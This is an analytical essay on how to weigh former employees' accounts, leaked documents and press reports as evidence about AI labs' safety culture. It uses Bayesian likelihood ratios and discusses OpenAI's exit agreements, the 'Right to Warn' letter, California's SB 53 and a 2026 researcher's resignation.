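# Insider accounts, leaks and investigative reporting as evidence on the culture of AI labs

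## What these sources can say about a company's culture, and how to weigh a report

A frontier AI developer, or AI lab, is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lab culture means the shared habits and expectations that determine how its staff act when safety, speed and money conflict, as opposed to the written policy. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) traces the related term "safety culture" to the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency assesses it by visiting plants and reviewing their documents and procedures.

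Interest in culture comes largely from the study of accidents. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reviewed disasters in spaceflight, aviation, medicine and finance and concluded that people inside had often known of the danger. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal could fail. Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem of its 737 MAX-8, and fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues list warning signs that a customer using the finished product does not see, including a culture of "no bad news", constant rush, weak internal controls and active concealment of risk.

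The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, grades nine developers, which will do as a list of the main companies:

- OpenAI began as a nonprofit research lab and makes ChatGPT.
- Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded, makes Claude.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes Gemini.
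- Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and develops its own models.
- xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok.
- DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai are Chinese developers.
- Mistral is French, and the leading European developer.

Even the Future of Life Institute's graders see these companies mostly from outside. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire. The institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies tell it, has to assume official reports are truthful, and may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure. It leaned on investigative journalism for practices that companies had not disclosed. Published policies add little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers and found commitments so vague that a reader could hardly tell whether a company had kept them. Outside knowledge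 is especially limited for models that companies use only internally, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors to see governance records and interview staff, but most outside assessments still rest on public information. The remaining sources are insiders (current and former employees, directors and contractors with direct knowledge), the documents they pass on, and the journalists they talk to.

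### Four kinds of claim

Insiders make different kinds of claims, often together. An *event* claim is that something happened (staff skipped a test). A *pattern* claim is that it usually happens (teams rush their tests). A *motive* claim is about why it happens (leaders care more about revenue than safety). A *forecast* is about what will happen next (this will end badly).

All four appeared around OpenAI in the spring of 2024. *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) recounts that Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team there, left saying that safety culture had taken "a back seat to shiny products", which is a claim about a pattern. In June a group of current and former employees published an open letter. One of its organisers, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence,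 meaning AI that can do anything a human can. That claim is mostly about motive. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the Times article, that "some employees believed" Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. On the same day Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page forecast of the path to superintelligence.

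An insider's access helps most in reporting specific events, because the employee witnessed them. An event also has a date, participants and usually some written record, so the company can rebut a false account, and an insider who invents one takes a risk.

A claim about a pattern usually covers more than one insider can see. An engineer knows one team well and others by rumour, and a member of a safety team mostly works on launches where safety is in dispute. Motives are even harder to establish, because colleagues can only infer a chief executive's priorities from decisions, and two people can leave the same meeting with opposite inferences. As for forecasts, whether things end badly depends on future technology, rival companies and governments, and working at a lab doesn't give someone inside knowledge of these. An insider may have seen an unreleased model do something alarming, in which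 case the useful part of the testimony is the account of that event.

### The likelihood ratio

How far a report should move a reader is a question with a compact mathematical answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) sets out for evidence at trial:

*posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds*

The prior odds are the odds a reader gives the charge before hearing the report, and the posterior odds are the odds after hearing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the charge is true, divided by its probability if the charge is false.

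A reader might start with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, that a company released a model without finishing a required test. A former employee then says that it did. The reader judges that someone in that position would say so with probability 60% if the charge were true and 20% if it were false. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the odds become 3 to 4. Two more witnesses with the same ratio, each speaking from separate knowledge, would raise the odds to 27 to 4. If those two merely repeat the first, however, the odds stay at 3 to 4. Once the first person has spoken, they would say the same thing whether or not the charge was true, so each has a ratio of 1.

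| What the reader has heard | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One witness | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Two independent witnesses | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Three independent witnesses | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| Three witnesses repeating one source | 3 to 4 | 43% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the ratio for a real former employee. Small changes in the ratio also make a large difference. At a ratio of 2 instead of 3, three independent witnesses bring the reader only to 67%. The formula is still useful because it makes the reader consider whether this person would have said the same thing even if it were false.

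It also guards against forgetting the prior, which is easy to do. Hartmann and Sprenger (2010), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, imagine a friend with a new car that has a 10% chance of being a Ford. The friend then arrives in a Ford, which has a probability of 80% if the new car is a Ford and 5% if it is not. They put the resulting probability that the new car is a Ford at about 94%. It should be 64%, because the likelihood ratio is 16 and the prior odds are 1 to 9, which gives odds of 16 to 9. Starting from even odds would give 94%. A reader of a gripping exposé can lose the prior too, since two specialists did so in a textbook example.

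By the same arithmetic, one proven event settles little about a company's culture, because careful companies sometimes skip tests too. Suppose a careless company has a 90% chance of skipping at least one test in a year and a careful company has a 50% chance. Certain proof of a skipped test then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, which raises the probability that the company is careless from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 31%. So the claims that a source's access supports best are individually rather weak evidence of culture. How managers treated the person who objected may be more telling than the skipped test.

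### Independence and corroboration

The jump from 43% to 87% depends on independence, and courts have gone badly wrong by assuming it. At the British trial of Sally Clark, whose two infant sons had died, a paediatrician put the chance of one sudden infant death in such a family at 1 in 8,543, then squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, squaring ignores any genetic or environmental cause the two deaths might share. The jury convicted Clark, and an appeal court later reversed the conviction.

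Accounts from former employees of one lab are only partly independent, because they also have causes in common, such as a team, a group chat, a manager they disliked, or a newspaper story they all read before giving interviews. If the second and third accounts in the example each multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, the odds reach 6.75 to 4, a probability of 63%.

What the witnesses agree on also matters. Bovens and Hartmann's *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* starts from the idea that a coherent story raises confidence when it comes from independent and partly reliable sources. Hartmann and Sprenger give the example of witnesses who all pick the same person from a line-up. Two witnesses who are guessing will agree half the time if the line-up holds two people, and one time in a hundred if it holds a hundred, but the larger line-up also makes any one person less likely to be the culprit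 to begin with. Still, an initially less plausible report from several independent witnesses can earn more confidence than a more plausible one, which *Testimony* (2003) calls "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. If three former employees say that safety was an afterthought, general resentment could explain their agreement. Their agreement is much harder to explain away if they separately say that a launch was moved up by nine days and name the same missing test. Copying would produce the same precise agreement, though, so the reader first has to establish whether the accounts are independent.

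Philosophers disagree about how much agreement among unreliable witnesses can support a claim. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, describes proofs that under certain conditions such agreement cannot raise the claim's probability. In the terms used here, three reports that each have a ratio of 1 also have a combined ratio of 1. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) argues that these results do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details.

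Ordinary readers are bad at discounting repetition of a single source. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 people invented news articles about the Japanese economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same set, except that the optimistic articles all cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Confidence in the optimistic view, measured on a 100-point scale, was 15 points higher in the first group than in the third, and 13 points higher in the second group than in the third. Participants could generally identify whom the articles had cited but did not use that information.

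The effect has limits. In a mock social media feed, *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* found that independent agreement persuaded people more than repetition did once they had seen enough claims. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes experiments in which the illusion shrank when people learned how the original sources had reached their conclusions.

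This mistake is easy to make with reporting on AI companies. In 2025 two watchdog groups published "The OpenAI Files", a long dossier on the company's leadership and culture. It drew on legal complaints, open letters, social media posts and press reports, and Nolan notes that media outlets had already published much of the material. The dossier is convenient for anyone new to the subject, but someone who had followed the original coverage should hardly change their view after reading the same charges again.

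### First-hand accounts, documents and memory

A first-hand account reports what the speaker saw, heard or did, while a second-hand account reports what the speaker was told or infers. Kokotajlo's "some employees believed" is second-hand by its wording. A retelling has at best the likelihood ratio of the account behind it, and usually less, since each teller may mishear or drop a qualification. A report may also have passed through more tellers than it seems. Nolan quotes Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, telling staff in 2023 that she was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", referring to Sam Altman, the chief executive. The quote came to Nolan through an earlier article by Karen Hao in The Atlantic, so the two articles count as one source for it.

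Corroboration means support from an independent source or from a document made at the time. The value of such documents is clearest when testimony can be compared with a recording, as in the Watergate scandal. In June 1973, John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, described dozens of White House meetings to a Senate committee in such detail that some writers called him a human tape recorder. The committee then learned that Nixon had been taping the Oval Office. In *John Dean's Memory*, Neisser (1981) compared Dean's testimony about two meetings with the transcripts.

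Dean's account of how the meeting of 15 September 1972 began was almost entirely wrong. He recalled Nixon opening with praise for his work, and recalled warning Nixon that the cover-up might one day unravel. In the transcript, Dean predicts that "nothing is going to come crashing down". He remembered Nixon saying repeatedly that a million dollars in hush money could be found, but placed the remarks in a meeting eight days before Nixon made them. His memory was good for the first hour of the meeting of 21 March 1973, when he delivered a prepared report. He was also right about the main thing, that there was a cover-up and that these people were in it. Neisser concludes that a memory that feels like one episode often stands for a series of similar ones, and that many of Dean's errors exaggerated his own role.

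This complicates the ranking of claims, because witnesses have better access to events than to patterns but may remember patterns better, at least those they lived through. A remembered meeting is decent evidence that something of the kind happened, but messages, calendars and test logs are better evidence of the date, the wording and who said it. Dean's testimony also shows how a witness can include an inferred motive in an account of an event. He had testified that Nixon was pleased when the indictments stopped at a minor figure, but when a senator pressed for the actual words, Dean admitted that the pleasure was "an inference of mine". This evidence comes from one man and two conversations, and Neisser guessed that Dean reconstructed more than most people would. Documents are biased too, since people write them for a purpose, but a message from the week of a launch cannot be influenced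 by a quarrel that began a year later.

### On the record, on background, off the record

Many insider accounts reach the public through reporters, on terms that determine what readers may learn about the source. The Associated Press (AP, 2024) warns its staff that not everyone understands these terms the same way, and wants the ground rules settled before the interview. By AP's definitions, *on the record* means the reporter may use the information and name the source. *On background* means the reporter may publish the information only on conditions negotiated with the source, who generally wants to be identified by position rather than by name. *Off the record* means the reporter may not publish the information. Oxford University Press' *Levels of attribution* adds *deep background*, under which a reporter may use the information but not attribute it to anyone.

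An unnamed source may still have first-hand knowledge. NBCU Academy's *On the Record, Off the Record Explained by Chuck Todd* tells reporters that anonymous sources must have direct knowledge before anything they say is reportable. But readers may not be able to tell how many independent accounts a report has. "Three people familiar with the matter" may be three people who sat in the meeting, or three people who heard about it from the same colleague. If the article says that they attended the meeting or read the messages, readers have some basis for judging whether the accounts are independent. Otherwise they have to rely on the reporter's judgment.

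Companies also speak to reporters on background. PR Daily's *How to safely go off the record with a reporter* quotes a 2021 complaint by Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology site The Verge, that big tech companies were treating background as a default or even a condition of reporting. An unnamed company official who denies an accusation may have no firsthand knowledge of the event, so the denial deserves the same scrutiny as an accusation from an unnamed source.

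## Former employees who speak publicly, and those who stay silent

Most people who leave an AI lab never discuss it in public. Who gets heard depends on whom the company hired, who left, what they signed, how much money they stood to lose, where they hoped to work next, which team they were on, and whether a journalist took an interest. This creates a selection effect, in which those who speak are not typical of all who could, so a reader cannot treat them like randomly chosen respondents to a small survey.

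### Hiring, leaving and the choice of team

Selection begins with who applies to work at a lab. People who think nobody should build these systems mostly don't apply, which makes insiders more favourable to the companies than outsiders are. But a lab that advertises its concern for safety also attracts people who will notice when it falls short. Platformer describes a cycle at Meta, Google and Twitter in which a company hires idealistic staff to build safeguards, executives lose interest as commercial pressure grows, and some of those staff speak out.

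OpenAI recruited many of its early staff from AI research and safety circles. After ChatGPT's success, it added hundreds of people, often from product, sales and marketing, as Goldman (2024) recounts in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*. An early researcher and a later product manager could disagree about whether anything had gone wrong with the same launch, so newer staff may stay silent because they apply a different standard rather than because they are afraid.

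Former employees' accounts lean towards criticism because contented employees tend to stay. Those who stay also seldom criticise their employer in public. The strength of this bias depends on why people leave, and many in this labour market have attractive offers. Fortune (2026) reports data from the research firm Zeki on researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind over twelve months. Of these, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The figures don't show whether they moved because of disillusion, money or a more interesting project. A company with few leavers also has few potential critics, whatever its culture. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left, while Meta hired three.

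The best-known critics of OpenAI in 2024 came mainly from its safety, policy and governance teams. They were well placed to see disputes over safety and had the most to lose when the company put its resources elsewhere. By August 2024, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). Yet Goldman noted in May that many dozens of employees were still working on safety, and left open whether they shared their former colleagues' concerns. Because the critics came mainly from these teams, public testimony leans towards criticism and towards the subject of safety. The public has heard much less from the people who sell the products or run the servers.

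### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew that it asked departing employees to sign away the right to criticise it. Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed the practice in a Vox article, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, on 17 May. The exit papers contained a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade former employees to criticise the company or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo refused to sign and said he had to give up what would probably have been a huge sum. OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so.

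Five days later Vox published the documents, which show how departing employees were pressured. The founding papers of the company that handled OpenAI's equity gave them 60 days to sign a general release or lose their stake. But in two cases Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative insisted on the deadline. Another employee wanted two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

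When one departing employee refused to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat and warned that it would shut him out of tender offers, the occasional events at which a private company lets people sell their shares. Without them, he might wait years to turn his equity into cash, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had not taken any equity away. Employees who signed received nothing beyond what they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

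Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, acknowledged to staff that the equity provision dated from 2019, while Altman said he had not known about it. The agreements are better evidence about OpenAI's culture than most of the criticism they may have suppressed, because anyone can read the documents and see how the company treated people who might object.

OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May to say it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it released most former staff from the clause, but not those it had also promised not to disparage.

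Outsiders could not easily tell how many people this freed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post from the following days, estimated that over 500 people might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported their release. The post said OpenAI had probably not written to everyone. In the comments, a former employee suggested another possible reason for so few reports. The email this person received lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so announcing the release seemed to breach it. This person asked the company for permission and got it, but others may never have asked.

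The agreements may also have mattered less than their terms suggest. Beth Barnes signed one and went on to lead METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Barnes could recall no decision influenced by fear of a financial penalty, and had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. This is one person's recollection, and Barnes had sold all of the equity the year before, so could no longer lose it.

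In Barnes's experience, ordinary confidentiality agreements do more to keep researchers quiet, because they cover anything a person learned at the lab. Labs can also put informal pressure on critics by becoming less willing to collaborate with them or by making life harder for their friends who still work there. And many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners. If Barnes is right about confidentiality, the release of May 2024 let former employees call OpenAI reckless in public, but not disclose inside information, such as a test result, that would show it.

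### Terms at other companies, and the next job

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms, though on a smaller scale as far as anyone has shown. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, disclosed in 2024 that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. McCandlish said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had begun removing them on 1 June, and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could reveal them. A former employee replied that theirs had been clear and had explicitly forbidden any mention of it. McCandlish then said that Anthropic was not denying that it had offered confidential agreements, and that everyone was now free to disclose them.

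Someone who turns down severance pay forgoes new money, whereas people leaving OpenAI risked losing what they already had. But a secret clause misleads the public in the same way at either company, because outsiders can't tell a satisfied former employee from one who has agreed to keep quiet.

Google DeepMind's best-known restriction is a paid non-compete period, which Business Insider reported in April 2025 could last up to a year for some of its researchers in Britain. The non-compete doesn't forbid criticism, but researchers whom the company is still paying have a reason to delay it, and after a year in such a fast-moving field, the details they could share are out of date.

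Former employees who need another job have a reason to stay silent even if no contract requires it. Only a few companies build frontier models, and 60% of the DeepMind leavers in Zeki's data went to three of them. An employer wary of leaks may hesitate to hire someone who has just published a complaint about their last employer. Former employees who still hold shares have a similar reason to stay silent, even if the company makes no threat, because they lose money if the criticism does it real damage.

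People who leave the industry are freer to speak, though not entirely free. Miles Brundage, who later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, left OpenAI in October 2024 to work on AI policy independently. Meyer reports that OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for this work. Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

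### The "Right to Warn" letter

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (June 2024) was an attempt to loosen these restraints. Thirteen current or former employees signed it, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Five of them still worked at one of the two companies. Six signed anonymously, including all four of OpenAI's current employees, so the only current employee to give a name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Those four were about 0.4% of OpenAI's roughly 1,000 staff, but that share is weak evidence of how many colleagues agreed, given what they might have risked by signing.

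The signatories argued that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. Ordinary whistleblower law was of little help, because it mostly protects reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not punish such criticism through people's vested equity;
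- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- let staff raise concerns with the public too, provided that they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, sympathised with the signatories but thought their charges lacked detail. Newton complained that people who sign such letters don't connect their general worries to particular products and decisions, and say little about what safe development would look like. Newton also reported the signatories' explanation that their agreements forbade them to say more.

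The letter's lack of detail is weak evidence either way. Someone with damaging facts under a confidentiality agreement would write a vague letter, and so would someone with a general sense of unease. OpenAI had released former employees from non-disparagement terms two weeks earlier, but they still had a duty of confidentiality, which could explain the vagueness. The signatories had good support for one charge, that companies used agreements to penalise criticism, because Vox had already published OpenAI's.

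### What whistleblower law now protects

California has since met part of their request. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation.

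The protection in SB 53 is narrow. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The Act protects employees who report such a risk only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That group could be a large part of the staff or just the safety team, and a court may have to decide. The Act also protects any employee who reports a breach of it, such as a large developer's misleading public statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Contractors have no protection, although labs often use them to test models. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500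 million in revenue, but the employee can also sue for damages.

The law matters less for what the public hears, because it covers reports only to certain people. The text on FindLaw lists the state Attorney General, federal authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the power to investigate, but not journalists. SB 53 would therefore protect an engineer who told the Attorney General about a concealed incident, but not one who told a newspaper. As a result, some of the most serious accounts may reach officials but not the public. Much of what insiders say about culture, such as that managers are impatient with safety work, would not qualify unless it amounted to a breach of the Act or a danger on the required scale.

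### What the number of critics can show

The number of people who speak out about a lab is an imperfect guide to its culture, because it depends both on how many have grievances and on what share of them go public. Suppose two labs each employ 3,000 people, about the size of OpenAI in mid-2025. At the first, which is fairly healthy, 2% of employees (60 people) have a serious grievance about safety. At the second, which is troubled, 10% do (300 people). If one in 20 of the aggrieved speaks publicly, the healthy lab will produce 3 critics on average and the troubled lab 15.

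The actual number will vary by chance. If people decide independently of one another, the probability of exactly *k* critics when the average is *m* follows the Poisson distribution:

*P(k) = mᵏ e⁻ᵐ / k!*

| What the reader learns | Probability at the healthy lab | Probability at the troubled lab | Likelihood ratio for "troubled" |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is at least one critic | 95% | almost 100% | 1.05 |
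| There are exactly three | 22% | 0.017% | 0.0008 |
| There are exactly ten | 0.081% | 4.9% | 60 |

Learning that a lab of this size has a critic is almost no evidence of trouble, because a healthy one would almost certainly have a critic too. A reader who had put the probability of trouble at 20% should raise it to 21%. Ten critics would raise it to 94%. If a thorough search found eight or more critics, that would be evidence of trouble. Seven or fewer would suggest that the lab was healthy, and only three would be strong evidence of it. An article about one dissenter isn't a thorough search, so it shows only that the lab has at least one critic.

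All of this assumes that aggrieved employees are equally likely to speak at both labs. Suppose instead that the troubled lab has harsher exit terms and more valuable equity, so that only one in 100 speaks. Its 300 aggrieved employees then produce 3 critics on average, the same as the other lab. Any given number of critics is now equally likely at either lab, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the count can't tell the labs apart. Exit terms can have this effect without silencing everybody, as long as they make speaking five times rarer where grievances are five times more common.

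When a lab lifts its restrictions on what former employees can say, more of them may criticize it publicly even if its culture hasn't worsened. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked a court for permission to file a brief accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Some of them might have stayed silent under the old restrictions, so comparing the number of critics before and after OpenAI lifted them in May 2024 is a poor way to tell whether the company's culture changed.

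People also don't decide independently whether to speak. The twelve filed together, and the thirteen signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter agreed on a text, so neither group counts as that many separate critics.

### Favourable and mixed accounts

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, published *Reflections on OpenAI* three weeks after resigning. According to *A former OpenAI engineer describes what it's really like to work there*, he left because he wanted to found another company, not because of any "drama". In a passage quoted in Hasnain's post, also called *Reflections on OpenAI*, French-Owen says he wrote the essay because there was a lot of noise about OpenAI but few first-hand accounts of what working there felt like.

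French-Owen's essay is mixed, but warmer than most of what former employees have published. OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people while he was there, and he was soon in the top 30% by length of service (Willison, 2025). He compared the early company to Los Alamos, where scientists built the first atomic bomb, and called it a group of "scientists and tinkerers" who accidentally created a hugely popular consumer app. He also wrote that more people worked on safety than readers of the company's online critics might guess, mostly on practical risks such as abuse and self-harm rather than theoretical ones such as runaway self-improvement.

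French-Owen's team built Codex, a coding tool, in seven weeks. Gizmodo quotes him on working until 11 or midnight most nights and on most weekends, with a newborn at home, and reports that the company compartmentalized information even internally. He did not present the pace as a scandal, though a member of a safety team might have described it as rushed.

French-Owen was unusually free to speak. He had co-founded a company that sold for $3.2 billion and planned to start another, so he hardly needed a reference from OpenAI. He also left after it had dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure papers, which makes his praise more informative than earlier praise. When Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident the company would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial", but readers couldn't know whether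 he was free to say otherwise. Still, as an engineer on a product team, French-Owen was poorly placed to know whether the company would delay a launch that its safety researchers opposed.

Other insiders have publicly defended and criticised their labs, sometimes in the same post, so they can't be counted only as critics or only as defenders. Jacob Hilton wrote a post in 2022 correcting what he saw as misconceptions about OpenAI, partly in the company's favour, and two years later signed the "Right to Warn" letter. In his farewell post, Brundage complained of growing limits on what he could publish at OpenAI and warned that no lab was ready for artificial general intelligence. He also encouraged people to work at the company, provided that they took seriously their own effect on its culture. Altman had commented on a draft, which may have softened the post.

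Employees who leave satisfied are probably underrepresented in public accounts. They have less reason to write, and a favourable account can make readers suspicious of its author rather than sympathetic. One commenter wrote that Hilton's 2022 post debunked claims that basically nobody made and had much the same effect as "safetywashing", meaning publicity that makes a company look safer than it is. Favourable accounts are also less newsworthy. French-Owen's essay got wide coverage, but Gizmodo's headline was about a culture of secrets and chaos, so even a mixed account can reach most readers as a complaint.

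Hearing from more contented former employees would correct the impression that leavers are unhappy. But counting their accounts would do little to distinguish a healthy lab from a troubled one, because contented people are a large majority at both. Suppose that, in the lab of 3,000, one in 1,000 of the people without a serious grievance publishes a favourable account. There are 2,940 such people if the lab is healthy and 2,700 if it is troubled, so either would produce about three accounts. A favourable account is more useful when it describes something that would have gone differently at a troubled lab, such as a launch that managers postponed because a tester objected.

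## Motive, grievance and competing interests in former employees' testimony

When a former employee criticises an AI lab, people who doubt the criticism often point to a motive: the speaker was fired, works for a competitor, owns shares or wants attention. A motive is a reason to doubt a claim only if it makes the speaker more likely to make that claim when it is false, and many motives don't.

### A motive to speak and a motive to lie

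Suppose a former employee who saw a company skip a required test would say so publicly with probability 10%. If the company had skipped nothing, the same person would still make the charge, perhaps by mistake, with probability 2%. The likelihood ratio is 5. Anger over a lost promotion might double these probabilities to 20% and 4%, because angry people are readier to air whatever they think they know. The ratio would still be 5, so the anger would only be a motive to speak. If the anger also made the person willing to invent things, and raised the probability of a false charge to 8%, the ratio would fall to 2.5. A reader who initially saw a 20% chance that the company had skipped the test would then raise that to 38% after hearing the charge, instead of 56%. Even a real motive to lie therefore usually weakens testimony without cancelling it.

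Grievance can also distort what an honest person believes. Someone who left on bad terms may sincerely remember a blunt meeting as a threat, or a budget decision as contempt for safety. This affects claims about patterns and motives more than claims about events, because they involve more interpretation. Four questions help in judging how much a motive matters:

- *Does the claim cost the speaker something?* American courts admit some hearsay on this ground, if the statement was so damaging to the speaker's own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. A cost is evidence of sincerity, but people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.
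- *Can anyone check it?* If so, the motive hardly matters. Whoever gave Vox OpenAI's exit papers may have hated the company, but the papers set a seven-day deadline all the same.
- *Did the speaker make it before the quarrel?* An email from March can't be revenge for a dismissal in April, although an employee who sees a dismissal coming might write one for protection.
- *Does it concede points to the other side?* Someone who only wants to do damage has little reason to volunteer that the company behaved well. A small concession is a cheap way to look fair, though, so it counts for most when it hurts the speaker's main argument.

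### Research on whistleblowers

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales identified who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, auditors 10%, and the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them to quit or significantly changed their job as a result. A whistleblower's grievance is therefore often a consequence of speaking up, and the fact that a critic lost their job doesn't establish that the grievance came before the criticism.

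The same study tested the effect of money. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the American government can receive a share of what it recovers. This matters most in healthcare, where the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of those in industries without such rewards. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous suits. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, found that stronger financial incentives under the Act were associated with more lawsuits and with a larger share that the government joined or that ended in a settlement. That share should have fallen if greed made whistleblowers careless.

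These results apply only loosely to AI labs. Dyck and colleagues filtered out weak cases before they began, so their figures can't show how often accusers are wrong. Both studies looked at money as a motive, not resentment. They also concern fraud, where an investigator can compare the accusation with invoices and accounts, while few claims about a lab's culture get that kind of check.

### Jacob Coxon's claims

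On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, according to paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024 had about 6 million. The larger audience is no reason to believe Coxon more than Leike. As Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, public attention to a warning can grow rapidly whether or not the warning is true.

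Coxon's main claims were these:

- OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".
- Anthropic's staff do understand the stakes, but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust nobody else to act responsibly.
- The people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and executives express more fear in private than to the press.
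- Neither company is acting responsibly.

The first three claims are about other people's beliefs and motives, and the fourth is a judgment that also depends on how dangerous the technology turns out to be. None describes a particular event. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, rather than fake.

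### What Coxon gave up and what he conceded

Coxon described his equity in an interview the next day, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. He said that he had been at Anthropic for four months, that employees' shares start to vest after six, and that he had left with none. He still had equity in OpenAI. Pearl (2026), in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, repeated the point about the Anthropic shares and credited Axios, so both articles rely on Coxon's own account. His start date is uncertain. paddo cites a Daily Caller report that he joined in July, which would mean he stayed ten weeks at most and left about four months before vesting instead of two. On either date, he left without Anthropic shares.

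Coxon was answering a common suspicion that warnings about AI's power are a form of advertising when he told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." That is a good answer about Anthropic, but his OpenAI shares are harder to interpret. They shouldn't sway a reader much either way, because he stood to profit if frightening warnings raise the value of AI companies and to lose money by criticising OpenAI if they lower it.

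Giving up his Anthropic equity is decent evidence that Coxon meant what he said, since he could have waited for it to vest. Stanciuc also reports that Coxon was leaving the industry, so he had no rival lab to please. But his sacrifice can't show that he was right about the danger, or that he understood his colleagues.

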